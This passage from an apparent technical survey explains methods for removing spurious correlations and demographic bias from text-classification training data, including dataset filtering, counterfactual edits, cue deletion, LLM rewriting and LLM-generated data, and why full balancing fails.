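*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a paper on the order of events in a text, trained 20 logistic regressions and removed examples that scored above 0.8. The score was the fraction of times an example was labeled correctly when held out of training, so an example held out ten times and labeled correctly nine times would have been removed.

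Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to reduce SNLI from 550,000 sentence pairs to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa on the remaining pairs. They tested the model on the three types of HANS sentence pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The types differ in how the hypothesis overlaps with the premise.

| Training data | Same words in any order | Unbroken sequence of words | Complete grammatical unit |
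|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 pairs | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 pairs | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The comparison with a random sample of the same size shows that the choice of examples mattered, although the last figure varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 15 points). The benefit was largely confined to word overlap, since results on two other collections of difficult test pairs differed little from those with the full dataset, ranging from 2.7 points lower to 2.1 points higher.

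A stricter filter reduced SNLI to 92,000 training pairs. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original dataset, but 62.6% when trained and tested on data filtered this way. A version given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. That is still well above the 33% expected from guessing if the labels were balanced, so some artifacts probably remained.

Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. People don't rely on the same shortcuts as a linear classifier, so the filter must also have removed pairs that were easy for legitimate reasons, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. The filter is also likely to increase the proportion of wrong labels, because it keeps examples whose labels the classifier fails to predict, and mislabelled examples tend to be among them.

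Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, looked more closely at what easy examples contribute. They trained a model once on all the data and recorded the probability $q_{i,e}$ that it gave to the correct label of example $i$ after each epoch $e$. The mean of these probabilities over all $E$ epochs is the example's confidence $c_i$, and their standard deviation is its variability $v_i$:

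$$c_i = \frac{q_{i,1} + \dots + q_{i,E}}{E}, \qquad
v_i = \sqrt{\frac{(q_{i,1}-c_i)^2 + \dots + (q_{i,E}-c_i)^2}{E}}.$$

Most examples have high confidence and low variability, and these are easy to learn. Those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, often because the label is wrong. Examples with high variability are ambiguous to the model. Unlike AFLite's score, confidence and variability together can separate ambiguous examples from probable labelling errors.

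Training RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous third of SNLI raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 61.8% to 63.5% compared with training on the full dataset, while in-distribution accuracy stayed about the same (92.2% compared with 92.0%). On WinoGrande, training on the most ambiguous third gave 87.6% out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with 86.6% for a third chosen by AFLite and 83.9% for the third with the highest confidence.

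However, when Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous examples, which made up less than a quarter of WinoGrande, it did no better than always giving the most common answer. Replacing a few of these examples with easy ones fixed the problem but somewhat lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. Easy examples seem to help the model start learning the task, so a developer should reduce their number without removing them all. The method also requires a complete training run before the final one.

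### Counterfactual examples

Developers can also remove a correlation by adding counterfactual examples, which are minimally edited copies of existing texts. The simplest kind swaps an identity term and keeps the label. If a dataset contains a toxic comment about Muslims, the developer adds the same comment about Christians, also labeled toxic. When every comment about either group is copied this way, the two groups have identical shares of toxic comments.

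Swapping the group mentioned in a comment and copying the old label assumes that the swap doesn't affect the correct label. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) includes automatic edits that violate this assumption. One original comment says that Judaism, Christianity and Islam all trace their origins to Abraham and are therefore related. The edited version begins "Bust Hispanic people are all the same" (the typo is also in the original comment). The edit turned a remark about religious history into an ethnic stereotype, and copying the old label would teach the classifier that the stereotype is harmless. Another edit turned a comment about men in women's restrooms into one about white people in black restrooms.

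Another kind of counterfactual example deliberately changes the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowd workers to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment, and SNLI pairs just enough to change the relation between the sentences. Anything the workers left unchanged, such as the film's genre, then appears once with each label, so it can't help predict the label. Classifiers trained only on the original texts often failed on the edited ones, and those trained only on the edited texts often failed on the originals. Classifiers trained on both did nearly as well on each set as classifiers trained only on that set.

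Later experiments on other test data had mixed results. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute this to the narrow range of edits that people make. Suppose a worker reverses a negative review by changing "boring" to "exciting" and "3 out of 10" to "8 out of 10", but leaves in "I checked my watch twice". That sentence signals boredom, but it now occurs with both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it. The edits teach the model to use the words that workers changed, but can keep it from learning equally valid signals that they left unchanged.

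Joshi and He also found that the edits can strengthen existing spurious correlations. Workers asked to turn an entailment into a contradiction often add "not", the same habit that linked negation to contradiction in SNLI. Solving either problem would require more varied edits rather than more of the same type, and varied edits take more time per example.

### Deleting cues, and the proxies that remain

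The obvious way to stop a classifier from using gender is to delete the words that reveal it. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, all forms of the pronouns "she" and "he", and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms from their biographies. They trained three kinds of occupation classifier, all simpler than BERT, with and without these words. For each one, they calculated the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women.

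| Classifier | With names and gender words | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Overall accuracy stayed about the same after the deletion. The gaps in true positive rate shrank but remained very large in some occupations, and they still tended to disadvantage the minority gender.

Deletion would be sufficient if the remaining text $\tilde X$ had the same distribution for both genders within each occupation $y$:

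$$P(\tilde X \mid G = g, Y = y) = P(\tilde X \mid G = g', Y = y).$$

The classifier's answer depends only on $\tilde X$, so it would then recognize the same share of women and men. To test the condition, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained models to predict gender from the edited biographies, using equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations. The bag-of-words model was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

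Deleting explicit gender words still leaves proxies, features that stand in for a group because they are correlated with it. The strongest proxies for gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". After the deletion, the neural network that predicted occupations gave "women" a larger weight in every occupation. Such a weight doesn't always produce a gap in true positive rate (TPR), since the network also used the word in occupations where the gap was small or absent.

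A longer list of deleted words would remove these five, but so many words correlate weakly with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues consider deleting them all infeasible. Some of them are also relevant to the task. A classifier that must recognize nurses needs the word "nursing", even though it is also a clue to gender. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) prompts a language model to mark an applicant's name and gendered words, but to leave words such as "nursing", "engineering" and "ballet" unmarked.

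Developers must also delete the cues from the texts the finished classifier receives. When a test biography contained "she", the neural network trained without the word gave it more weight than the network trained with it did. The first network had never seen "she" with an occupation label, but it used pretrained word vectors, in which "she" is similar to words like "woman".

### Rewriting texts to hide their authors

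Writing style can also give clues about a text's author, and no list of words will cover it. Barker and Kazakov (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rewrite 10,000 reviews of Disneyland parks by visitors from ten locations. They then trained classifiers to predict a reviewer's location, and also the star rating to check that the meaning had survived. The table gives the results for the more accurate of their two models on the original reviews.

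| Version of the reviews | Location guessed correctly | Rating predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Names of people and places removed | 47.5% | 56.4% |
| Simplified | 39.2% | 57.9% |
| Formal English | 36.9% | 57.8% |
| British English | 35.6% | 56.8% |
| Neutral English, without cues to nationality | 32.9% | 56.6% |

Always guessing the most common location would be right 25% of the time. Removing names therefore eliminated only about an eighth of the classifier's advantage over this baseline, while the neutral rewrite eliminated more than two thirds. The British version worked because it made all the writers sound British to the same degree.

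For example, the word "queue" appeared in about 13% of British reviews and 1% of American ones before simplification, and in about 1% and 0.1% afterwards. It was still roughly ten times as common in British reviews, but too rare to identify many of them.

Some of the improvement may come from the rewrites being shorter. The prompts specified at most 50 tokens, whereas the originals could have 100 words. But length can't explain why the location was harder to guess from the neutral version than from the simplified one, which had the same limit. A rewriting model can also put clues back. The researchers removed the word "Paris" before rewriting, yet it became more useful for guessing the location in the formal version, probably because ChatGPT inferred the park from the context.

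Barker and Kazakov measured how well a classifier could identify a group, not whether a classifier for another task treated the groups more equally. De-Arteaga and colleagues' results suggest that a weaker group signal reduces a TPR gap, but these figures are not enough to infer by how much. A language model would also have to rewrite every new text before classification, which adds computation to each prediction.

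### Two automated pipelines

Recent work combines these steps and lets language models carry out most of them. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built a pipeline that first has GPT-4.1 propose words for each group, which a person then checks. A program counts these words and calculates how far the $M$ groups are from being mentioned equally often:

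$$DR = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{\text{count}_i}{\sum_j \text{count}_j} - \frac{1}{M}\right|.$$

The test corpus of 50 million tokens contained 235,461 female and 592,243 male words. The female share is 28.4%, so the score is 0.216. Next, language models identify stereotypes and remove the strongest ones. The last step replaces words for the more common group with words for the less common one. A language model helps choose the substitute and checks the new sentence for grammatical and factual errors. The pipeline leaves many historical and political sentences unchanged.

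These checks improved the edits but limited how much text the pipeline could change. A person judged 100 sentences for each attribute and counted how often the decision to swap or not was correct.

| Attribute | Correct decisions, simple swaps | Correct decisions, checked swaps | Reduction in DR, simple swaps | Reduction in DR, checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 44% | 63% |
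| Age | 23% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 47% | 7% |

Many sentences contain "he" or "she" without being about gender, so swapping the pronouns does no harm. But writers seldom mention a person's religion or age unless it matters to the sentence, so few of those sentences would still make sense with a different religion or age.

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three language models on the data they had edited for gender. Many earlier studies had compared a model fine-tuned on edited data only with the original pretrained model. That comparison can't separate the effect of the edits from the effect of fine-tuning, so the researchers also fine-tuned each model on unedited text of a similar size. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results on three common bias tests were:

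| Version of the model | RedditBias (ideal: 0) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal: 0.5) | BBQ (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | −4.75 | 0.641 | 0.112 |
| Fine-tuned on unedited text | −1.16 | 0.603 | 0.016 |
| Fine-tuned with simple swaps | −1.41 | 0.631 | 0.056 |
| Fine-tuned with checked swaps | −1.55 | 0.625 | 0.077 |

Both edited datasets seem to have reduced bias on every test compared with the pretrained model, but the unedited text reduced it more. The results were less consistent for the smaller models, where the edited data reduced bias more than the unedited text on some tests.

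The edits did have an effect in a simpler test, where the model completed sentences about people in various occupations. For stereotypically male occupations, female words made up about 20% of the gendered words after fine-tuning on unedited text and 47% after fine-tuning on text with checked swaps. For stereotypically female occupations, the share also rose, from 60% to 74%, which strengthened the stereotype. It rose in both groups because the pipeline had only replaced male words with female ones. None of these tests involved a text classifier, but tests of a classifier also need a comparison with fine-tuning on unedited text, because fine-tuning on any new text can change a model's errors.

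Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, did include this control, and tested their method on classification. They define the goal in terms of information gain, the amount by which knowing a feature $B$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$IG(Y,B) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

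In the CivilComments data above, the uncertainty about the label is 0.51 bits, and knowing whether a comment mentions an identity reduces it by only 0.012 bits. Balancing the labels alone would raise the gain to about 0.03 bits. The gain is zero exactly when $P(y \mid b) = P(y)$ for every label and every value of the feature. Sun and colleagues also want the labels to be equally common, so their target is an equal number of examples with each label for every value $b$:

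$$N(y_i, b) = N(y_j, b).$$

The researchers first fine-tune a model on the original data and use an existing automatic method to find features that the model relies on, such as negation words in sentiment analysis. They then use linear programming to find the smallest number of examples to rewrite. The language model rewrites these itself, changing the feature but keeping the label. For instance, it can add a negation to a positive review by replacing "remembering" with "cannot forget". It checks whether the feature has changed and stops after three failed attempts. Finally, the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the new dataset.

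They tried this on a mixture of tasks with 10,000 examples from each of five datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Test data | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | MNLI (in-distribution) | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| Inference | SNLI | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Inference | HANS | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | QQP (in-distribution) | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Paraphrase | MRPC | 75.3% | 77.4% |
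| Paraphrase | PAWS | 62.2% | 65.3% |

The method gained 2 to 4 points out-of-distribution and lost about half a point in-distribution. Accuracy on sentiment analysis, already above 95%, hardly changed. The rewritten data also helped a different model, Gemma 2 9B, which gained 1.5 points on HANS and 3.4 on PAWS, so other teams can reuse the data without repeating the rewriting. The gap between QQP and PAWS is still about 20 points. Balancing can only remove the correlations that the detection step finds, and the rewriting model may introduce patterns of its own that nobody has checked for.

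## Using language models to write training data

If a developer has only five examples of a group, a language model can write more. Resampling is little help in that case because it can only repeat or discard existing texts. The generated texts may be more varied than copies, but they may also contain the model's own stereotypes, which a classifier trained on them will learn along with the task.

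### Filling a gap in test scores

Wang and colleagues tried to fill such a gap in data from the California Science Test, where eighth-graders write short answers and human raters score them 0, 1 or 2. Few answers by English learners get a 2.

Their method, BRIDGE, assumes that the content of an answer determines its score and that only the language shows which group the student belongs to. GPT-4o rewrites another student's top-scoring answer in the language patterns of English learners. In an invented example, "The ice melted because heat moved into it from the air" could become "The ice is melt because the heat of air go inside". The new text automatically gets the top score. A second, smaller model then estimates the probability that a real student wrote it, and Wang and colleagues keep only texts whose estimated probability is above 0.6.

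To support the assumption, they show that a linear classifier can tell the two groups' answers apart even when the scores are equal. They infer that the difference must be stylistic. That doesn't quite follow, because answers with different content can easily get the same score on a three-level scale.

Wang and colleagues chose five test items with about 200,000 answers each. They set aside 30% of the answers for validation and testing, then imitated a small dataset by training BERT on 1% of the rest, or about 1,400 answers per item. Judging by the published totals, only 5 to 26 of each item's training answers were top-scoring answers by English learners.

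They then added 20 more answers of this kind, which were either real answers from the unused 99%, copies of the existing ones (oversampling), GPT-4o paraphrases of the existing ones, or BRIDGE texts. They trained every version with ten random seeds. The table shows how many percentage points the model added to the gap in top scores between English learners and other students (mean ± standard deviation).

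| Item | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 ± 0.81 | 0.25 ± 0.93 | 1.07 ± 0.54 | 0.82 ± 0.94 | −0.14 ± 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.32 ± 0.39 | 0.88 ± 0.72 | 1.21 ± 0.38 | 1.32 ± 0.24 | 0.97 ± 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.73 ± 0.66 | 0.34 ± 1.30 | 0.36 ± 1.11 | 0.75 ± 1.09 | 0.31 ± 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.56 ± 1.26 | 1.70 ± 0.92 | 2.00 ± 0.69 | 2.23 ± 0.69 | 1.70 ± 0.50 |
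| 5 | 1.35 ± 1.02 | 1.31 ± 0.43 | 1.19 ± 0.54 | 1.42 ± 0.27 | 0.50 ± 0.87 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

Without added data, the model amplified the gap on every item by 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points, making it 3.4% to 9.0% wider. BRIDGE cut the average amplification by a little under half and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Copies and paraphrases had almost no effect on average, probably because they added nothing new to the few original answers.

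On item 4, every kind of added data raised the amplification, including real answers, so the generated text can't be the only cause. But the increases are small compared with the spread across seeds. BRIDGE's increase of 0.14 points is about a third of its standard error, and even the increase from paraphrasing is only about one and a half standard errors. It is safer to conclude that none of the methods helped on this item than that they all did harm.

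The same caution applies to the successes. Wang and colleagues report significant reductions on items 1 and 5, but by a rough calculation from the published spreads, these are three standard errors on item 1 and only two on item 5. BRIDGE had a lower average than real answers on three items, though the difference on items 1 and 3 is well within the noise. The result from a single trained model could easily differ from these averages by a full percentage point.

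The filter's contribution is similarly uncertain. On item 3, amplification was almost unchanged at 0.71 points when BRIDGE was used without the filter, but fell to 0.31 with the filter. Spot checks suggested that GPT-4o had produced fewer good texts for this item than for the others.

Training on more data from an underrepresented group can also overcorrect. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training sets of real answers from the same test, keeping the sets for each item the same size but varying the share written by English learners. On items with only about 200 answers by English learners, the median gap in mean scores between them and other students was 0.49 points in the human ratings and 0.47 in the scores from a model trained on the natural mix of students. The gap shrank to 0.37 for models trained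 on equal numbers of answers from both groups, and to 0.14 for models trained only on answers by English learners.

Low accuracy may explain part of this shrinkage, since it can make a gap look small. The model trained only on English learners' answers had a median accuracy of 54%. On items with 1,000 or more answers by English learners, Guo and colleagues found no significant distortion with any training set. With only a handful of items, their comparisons were probably too coarse to detect effects as small as those in the BRIDGE experiment, where the mean score gap widened by at most 0.028 points on average. Their results still suggest that generated answers are most useful when real ones are very scarce.

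### Bias inheritance

BRIDGE tightly limits what the generator can write. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied generation with fewer limits. They had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies and answer opinion questions, mixed its output with human data, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. Generated data made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the total.

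The prompts introduced six kinds of bias. Some prompts described one person, while others presented two people and, for biographies, asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". Each of these two formats had three versions, which gave a single trait such as gender, a combination of traits such as age, gender and culture, or only a name. The researchers also used a neutral prompt that named only the profession. They tested the models on ten tasks: classifying biographies by profession, recommending whom to hire, recommending salaries, writing stories, and detecting six kinds of unwanted text, such as spam, hate speech and social bias.

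In the biography task, generated data raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women, whatever the kind of bias or the share of generated text. This narrowed the gap between them, since the charts show accuracies of roughly 84% to 87% for women and 80% to 82% for men. Li and colleagues describe the gap as widening, which fits their salary results better. Men's recommended salaries were already higher, and they generally rose by more than women's.

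The source of the harm is also less clear than the term "inheritance" implies. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect. If the classifier's only problem had been too few examples of women, these texts should have helped. Li and colleagues suggest imbalances in pretraining as a cause, and they also found that generated and human texts had clearly different internal vectors. Their experiments don't separate the effect of stereotypes from that of generated text in general, which would require testing generated biographies with the stereotypes removed.

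The fine-tuning data for the detection tasks were opinion questions, answered by people in international surveys or by Llama playing someone from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. Li and colleagues measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the labels equally. When 10% or 20% of the data were generated, performance generally improved at detecting spam, vulgarity, hate speech and offensive language. Performance generally fell on tasks more directly about prejudice, such as detecting misogyny or homophobia, and it fell further as the share of generated data grew.

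The direction of the effect depended on which model generated the text. After training on a mixture that was half its own text, GPT-4o-mini recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. It also hired women more often, though it had already favoured them in hiring. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters all shifted towards men in both salaries and hiring, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shifted towards women.

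Li and colleagues tried three remedies. One puts a warning before each generated text, saying that it may contain bias. Another masks names and other words that reveal a group, and replaces "he" and "she" with "they". The last adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$L_{\text{align}} = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\phi] \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the model's internal vector for a text. The penalty grows with the distance between the average human text and the average generated one.

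All three methods reduced the loss of accuracy on women's biographies. The warning worked best there, and the penalty worked best for hiring and salaries. Masking was the weakest on the gender tasks, because a biography can be stereotyped without any gendered words. None of the methods worked reliably across tasks, and with half the data generated, the penalty still left some salary gaps larger than they were without generated data. The penalty also compares only averages, so if a generator made male nurses sound like doctors and female doctors sound like nurses, the averages could stay the same while the stereotype grew stronger.

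### Several rounds of generated text

Generated text can end up in the training data of later models, which then generate more of it. This can lead to *model collapse*. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models sample rare events and unusual wording less often than they occur in the data, so each generation loses a little more of the variety in the original text.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* tests whether bias grows in the same way. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers for all 28 occupations. Then, for five rounds, the model wrote a new set of biographies and was trained on it. In the seeded version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so on average it wrote about half of each text. In the few-shot version, it wrote whole biographies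 after seeing three human-written examples.

The researchers measured bias on human-written test biographies, where the model had to choose between the right occupation and a related one. The gap is the root mean square of the differences in true positive rate between men and women:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}\big(\mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{men}} - \mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}\big)^2}.$$

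They also recorded accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four possible answers per question. As a control, they kept training one model on the human biographies. In the table, round 0 is the model after its initial training on human text.

| Round | Gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Gap, human text | MMLU, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
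| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 | 12.57 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 | 11.31 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 | 12.44 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 | 12.57 | 34.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 | – | – |

With seeded generation, the gap rose from 13.18 to 20.37 percentage points in four rounds. It did not rise in the control, so repeated training on biographies can't explain the increase. In round 4, the model recognized male attorneys 45 points more often than female ones, with "paralegal" as the alternative answer. It recognized female interior designers 49 points more often than male ones, with "architect" as the alternative.

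The researchers conclude that fairness deteriorates before the model's general performance does, so a decline in fairness could serve as an early warning. Part of their evidence is that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell from 16.07 to 10.55 over the five seeded rounds. But they measured it on each round's own training data. A model usually finds its own text easier to predict, so lower perplexity on that text doesn't show that the model is still good at predicting human writing.

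MMLU is a better check, and it only partly supports the claim. In the first seeded round, the gap grew by 2.7 points while MMLU fell by 0.2. Over the next two rounds, the gap hardly changed and MMLU fell another 6.4 points. The gap grew most after that, when general performance had already dropped considerably. Generated text caused little of this drop, since MMLU fell almost as far in the control.

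In the few-shot version, the gap peaked in round 2 and then returned almost to its starting value, but the model had not become fair again. Its accuracy on occupations fell from 80.1% to 71.7%, and its MMLU score ended at the level of random guessing. The gap after round 5 would not have shown this damage on its own.

The best support for the claim that bias can grow while a classifier appears to improve comes from a variant in which the researchers started each round from the same earlier model and changed only the generated text. After four few-shot rounds, the gap had grown to 19.66 points, although accuracy on occupations had risen to 83.4% and the MMLU score had fallen by less than 3 points.

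The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper reports one result per condition, without showing how results vary across seeds, and the figures for single occupations change sharply between rounds. For physicians, the gap was 5 points in the third seeded round, 44 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. Because the measure squares each gap, three occupations account for more than half of the peak value. Larger models may also behave differently.

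### When generated data help

One obvious difference between these experiments is the amount of generated text. BRIDGE added 20 texts to about 1,400, while each of Qwen's rounds used only new generated or half-generated biographies. But Li and colleagues found effects even when 5% of the text was generated, so a small amount is not necessarily safe.

Which choices are left to the generator probably matters more. In BRIDGE, human raters had already judged the content, and Wang and colleagues chose the group and score that the new texts would represent. GPT-4o supplied only the wording. In the biography experiments, the generator also produced the details about a male nurse or a female professor, where gender stereotypes can enter. Because GPT-4o supplies the wording in BRIDGE, the method should be less suitable for essays scored partly on language, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

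The method of generation can strengthen a skew even when the model has learned the true frequencies. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that amplification over repeated rounds depends on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Many generators have a temperature setting $T$, which replaces each probability $p_k$ with

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

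Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 70% and "he" 30% in biographies of nurses. At $T = 1$, its texts keep these proportions. At $T = 0.5$, the share of "she" rises to 84%. If a new model learns that share and generates text at the same temperature, the share rises to 97%. The decision rule exaggerates a skew in the same way, but here the exaggerated proportions become training data. Qwen's temperature was 0.9, at which four rounds of training and generation would raise 70% only to about 78%.

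Keeping human text in the training mix is the standard protection against model collapse, but it may not be enough against bias. Li and colleagues mixed equal parts of fresh human biographies and generated ones in each of five rounds. Accuracy still fell for both genders, and the salary gap widened.

A developer may also have plenty of real texts and need a model only to label them. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyzed a stronger model that learns from a weaker model's labels. In their regression theory, the stronger model always surpasses the weaker one if it gets enough labelled examples and the minority group has the same share in the weaker model's training data as in the data it labels. The advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the two shares grows, and it can vanish however many examples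 there are. Balancing the unlabelled texts could therefore reduce the stronger model's advantage if the weaker model learned from skewed ones. Liu and colleagues name only image benchmarks, so the result still needs to be tested on text.

The experiments on generated text differ in their tasks, generators and measures, and in how much of the text the generator determines, so they can't show which difference matters most. A direct test would repeat BRIDGE but let GPT-4o invent the content of the answers as well as their wording. If amplification were then higher than with the BRIDGE texts, that would show that the human-scored content had kept the generator's bias out.

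## Why it is hard to debias a large dataset fully

Balancing, filtering and rewriting remove only the correlations that someone, or some program, has found. A large dataset usually contains many more, and some researchers argue that no amount of editing can remove them all without ruining the data. Their argument has four premises:

1. In a task that requires understanding language, no single word should reveal the label.
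2. People have habits when they write or select texts, so some words do reveal it, and these links become easier to detect as a dataset grows.
3. A dataset in which no single word reveals the label can still contain shortcuts made of several words.
4. A dataset in which no combination of words reveals the label has nothing left to learn.

### Small habits in large datasets

The word "amazing" can appear in an enthusiastic review, in a sarcastic one, or after "not". Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, conclude that a test of language understanding should make such words useless on their own. With two labels, their criterion is

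$$P(Y = 1 \mid X_i = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every word } i,$$

where $X_i = 1$ means that the text contains word $i$. With three labels, the value is one third.

They then model what human habits do to such a dataset. Someone draws texts from a perfectly balanced source, but whenever a negative text contains "amazing", the person discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. All the positive texts with the word survive, and so does a share $1-r$ of the negative ones, so the positive share becomes

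$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

Discarding one in 13 negative texts is enough to raise the share of positive texts from 50% to 52%. Gardner and colleagues believe that many habits have a similar result, though not that people literally choose texts this way.

Collecting more texts from the same people doesn't bring the share back to 50%, but it does make the deviation easier to detect. The z-statistic measures how many standard errors lie between the observed share $\hat p$ and the expected share $p_0$:

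$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of texts that contain the word. For a share of 52%, the deviation is 0.02. With 100 texts, the standard error is 0.05 and $z$ is 0.4, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 texts, the standard error is 0.005 and $z$ is 4, a value that chance alone would reach or exceed about once in 32,000 tests.

Testing a whole vocabulary requires a stricter threshold, because a few words will have high values by chance. For the approximately 28,000 different words in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues set the threshold at a $z$ of about 5, so that the risk of even one false alarm was at most 1%. A very large number of words exceeded it, including "for" and "to", which were linked to the neutral label, and "there" and "near", which were linked to entailment. Earlier studies had ranked words by the strength of their link to a label,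 a method that tends to miss common words with a slight skew.

The researchers tested whether models learn these links using ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. They gave it a single word as the premise or hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The high-$z$ words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. However, classifiers aren't used on single words in practice, and the high-$z$ words probably included strong cues such as "nobody", so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of slight skews.

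A high $z$ also doesn't mean that a skew is large. Someone who guesses the label from a word with a 52% share will be right 52% of the time, however many texts the dataset contains. But if a text contained 100 such words, each independently pointing to the right label 52% of the time, a majority vote among them would be right about 66% of the time. The harm from slight skews therefore depends on how many of them point the same way within one text, which a word-by-word test doesn't measure.

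Hiring more annotators cancels out personal habits but not shared ones, such as those that come from the instructions. Editing texts by hand can help if the edits change the label about half of the time, according to a proof that Gardner and colleagues consider only a guideline because its assumptions are unrealistic. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly skewed toward one label. In a set of film reviews, the editors reversed the label every time, and the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals. A likely reason is that reversing the label also reverses the skew of every unchanged word, so such counterfactual examples need to be combined with the originals.

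### Balanced words and unbalanced pairs

Suppose a developer did manage to balance every word. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show with a toy dataset why that would not be enough:

| Training text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so none of them predicts the sentiment by itself. A model can still get every example right by memorizing the pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misclassify "not very good". It will also have to guess the sentiment of "good" alone, since it has learned nothing about single words.

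Balancing pairs of words as well as single words is difficult. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million possible pairs. Most never occur, but a text with 20 different words contains 190 pairs, so adding one text to balance a single pair changes the counts of 189 others. Identifying the pairs that need balancing is also hard. With 50 million tests and the same 1% risk of a false alarm, the threshold for $z$ is about 6.3. A pair that occurs in 100 texts would exceed it only if about 82 or more of those texts had the same label, so the tests would miss most moderate skews in rare pairs.

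Balancing pairs can also destroy the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the XOR function, whose answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the original data, neither input reveals the answer alone, but the two together determine it. To balance the pairs, a developer has to add each one again with the opposite label:

| Inputs | Original label | Label of the added example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
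| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every input now has both labels, so no model can learn anything from the data. The sentiment phrases would also have both labels, so a model could not learn from the pair "not good", as it should.

In longer texts, the label can still depend on combinations of three or more words after all pairs are balanced. But if a developer balances every combination up to the length of the longest text, no signal remains. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate degree of balancing could remove all the shortcuts while keeping the task learnable. Their examples show that complete balancing fails, but they don't show that moderate balancing is useless.

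### Correlations worth keeping

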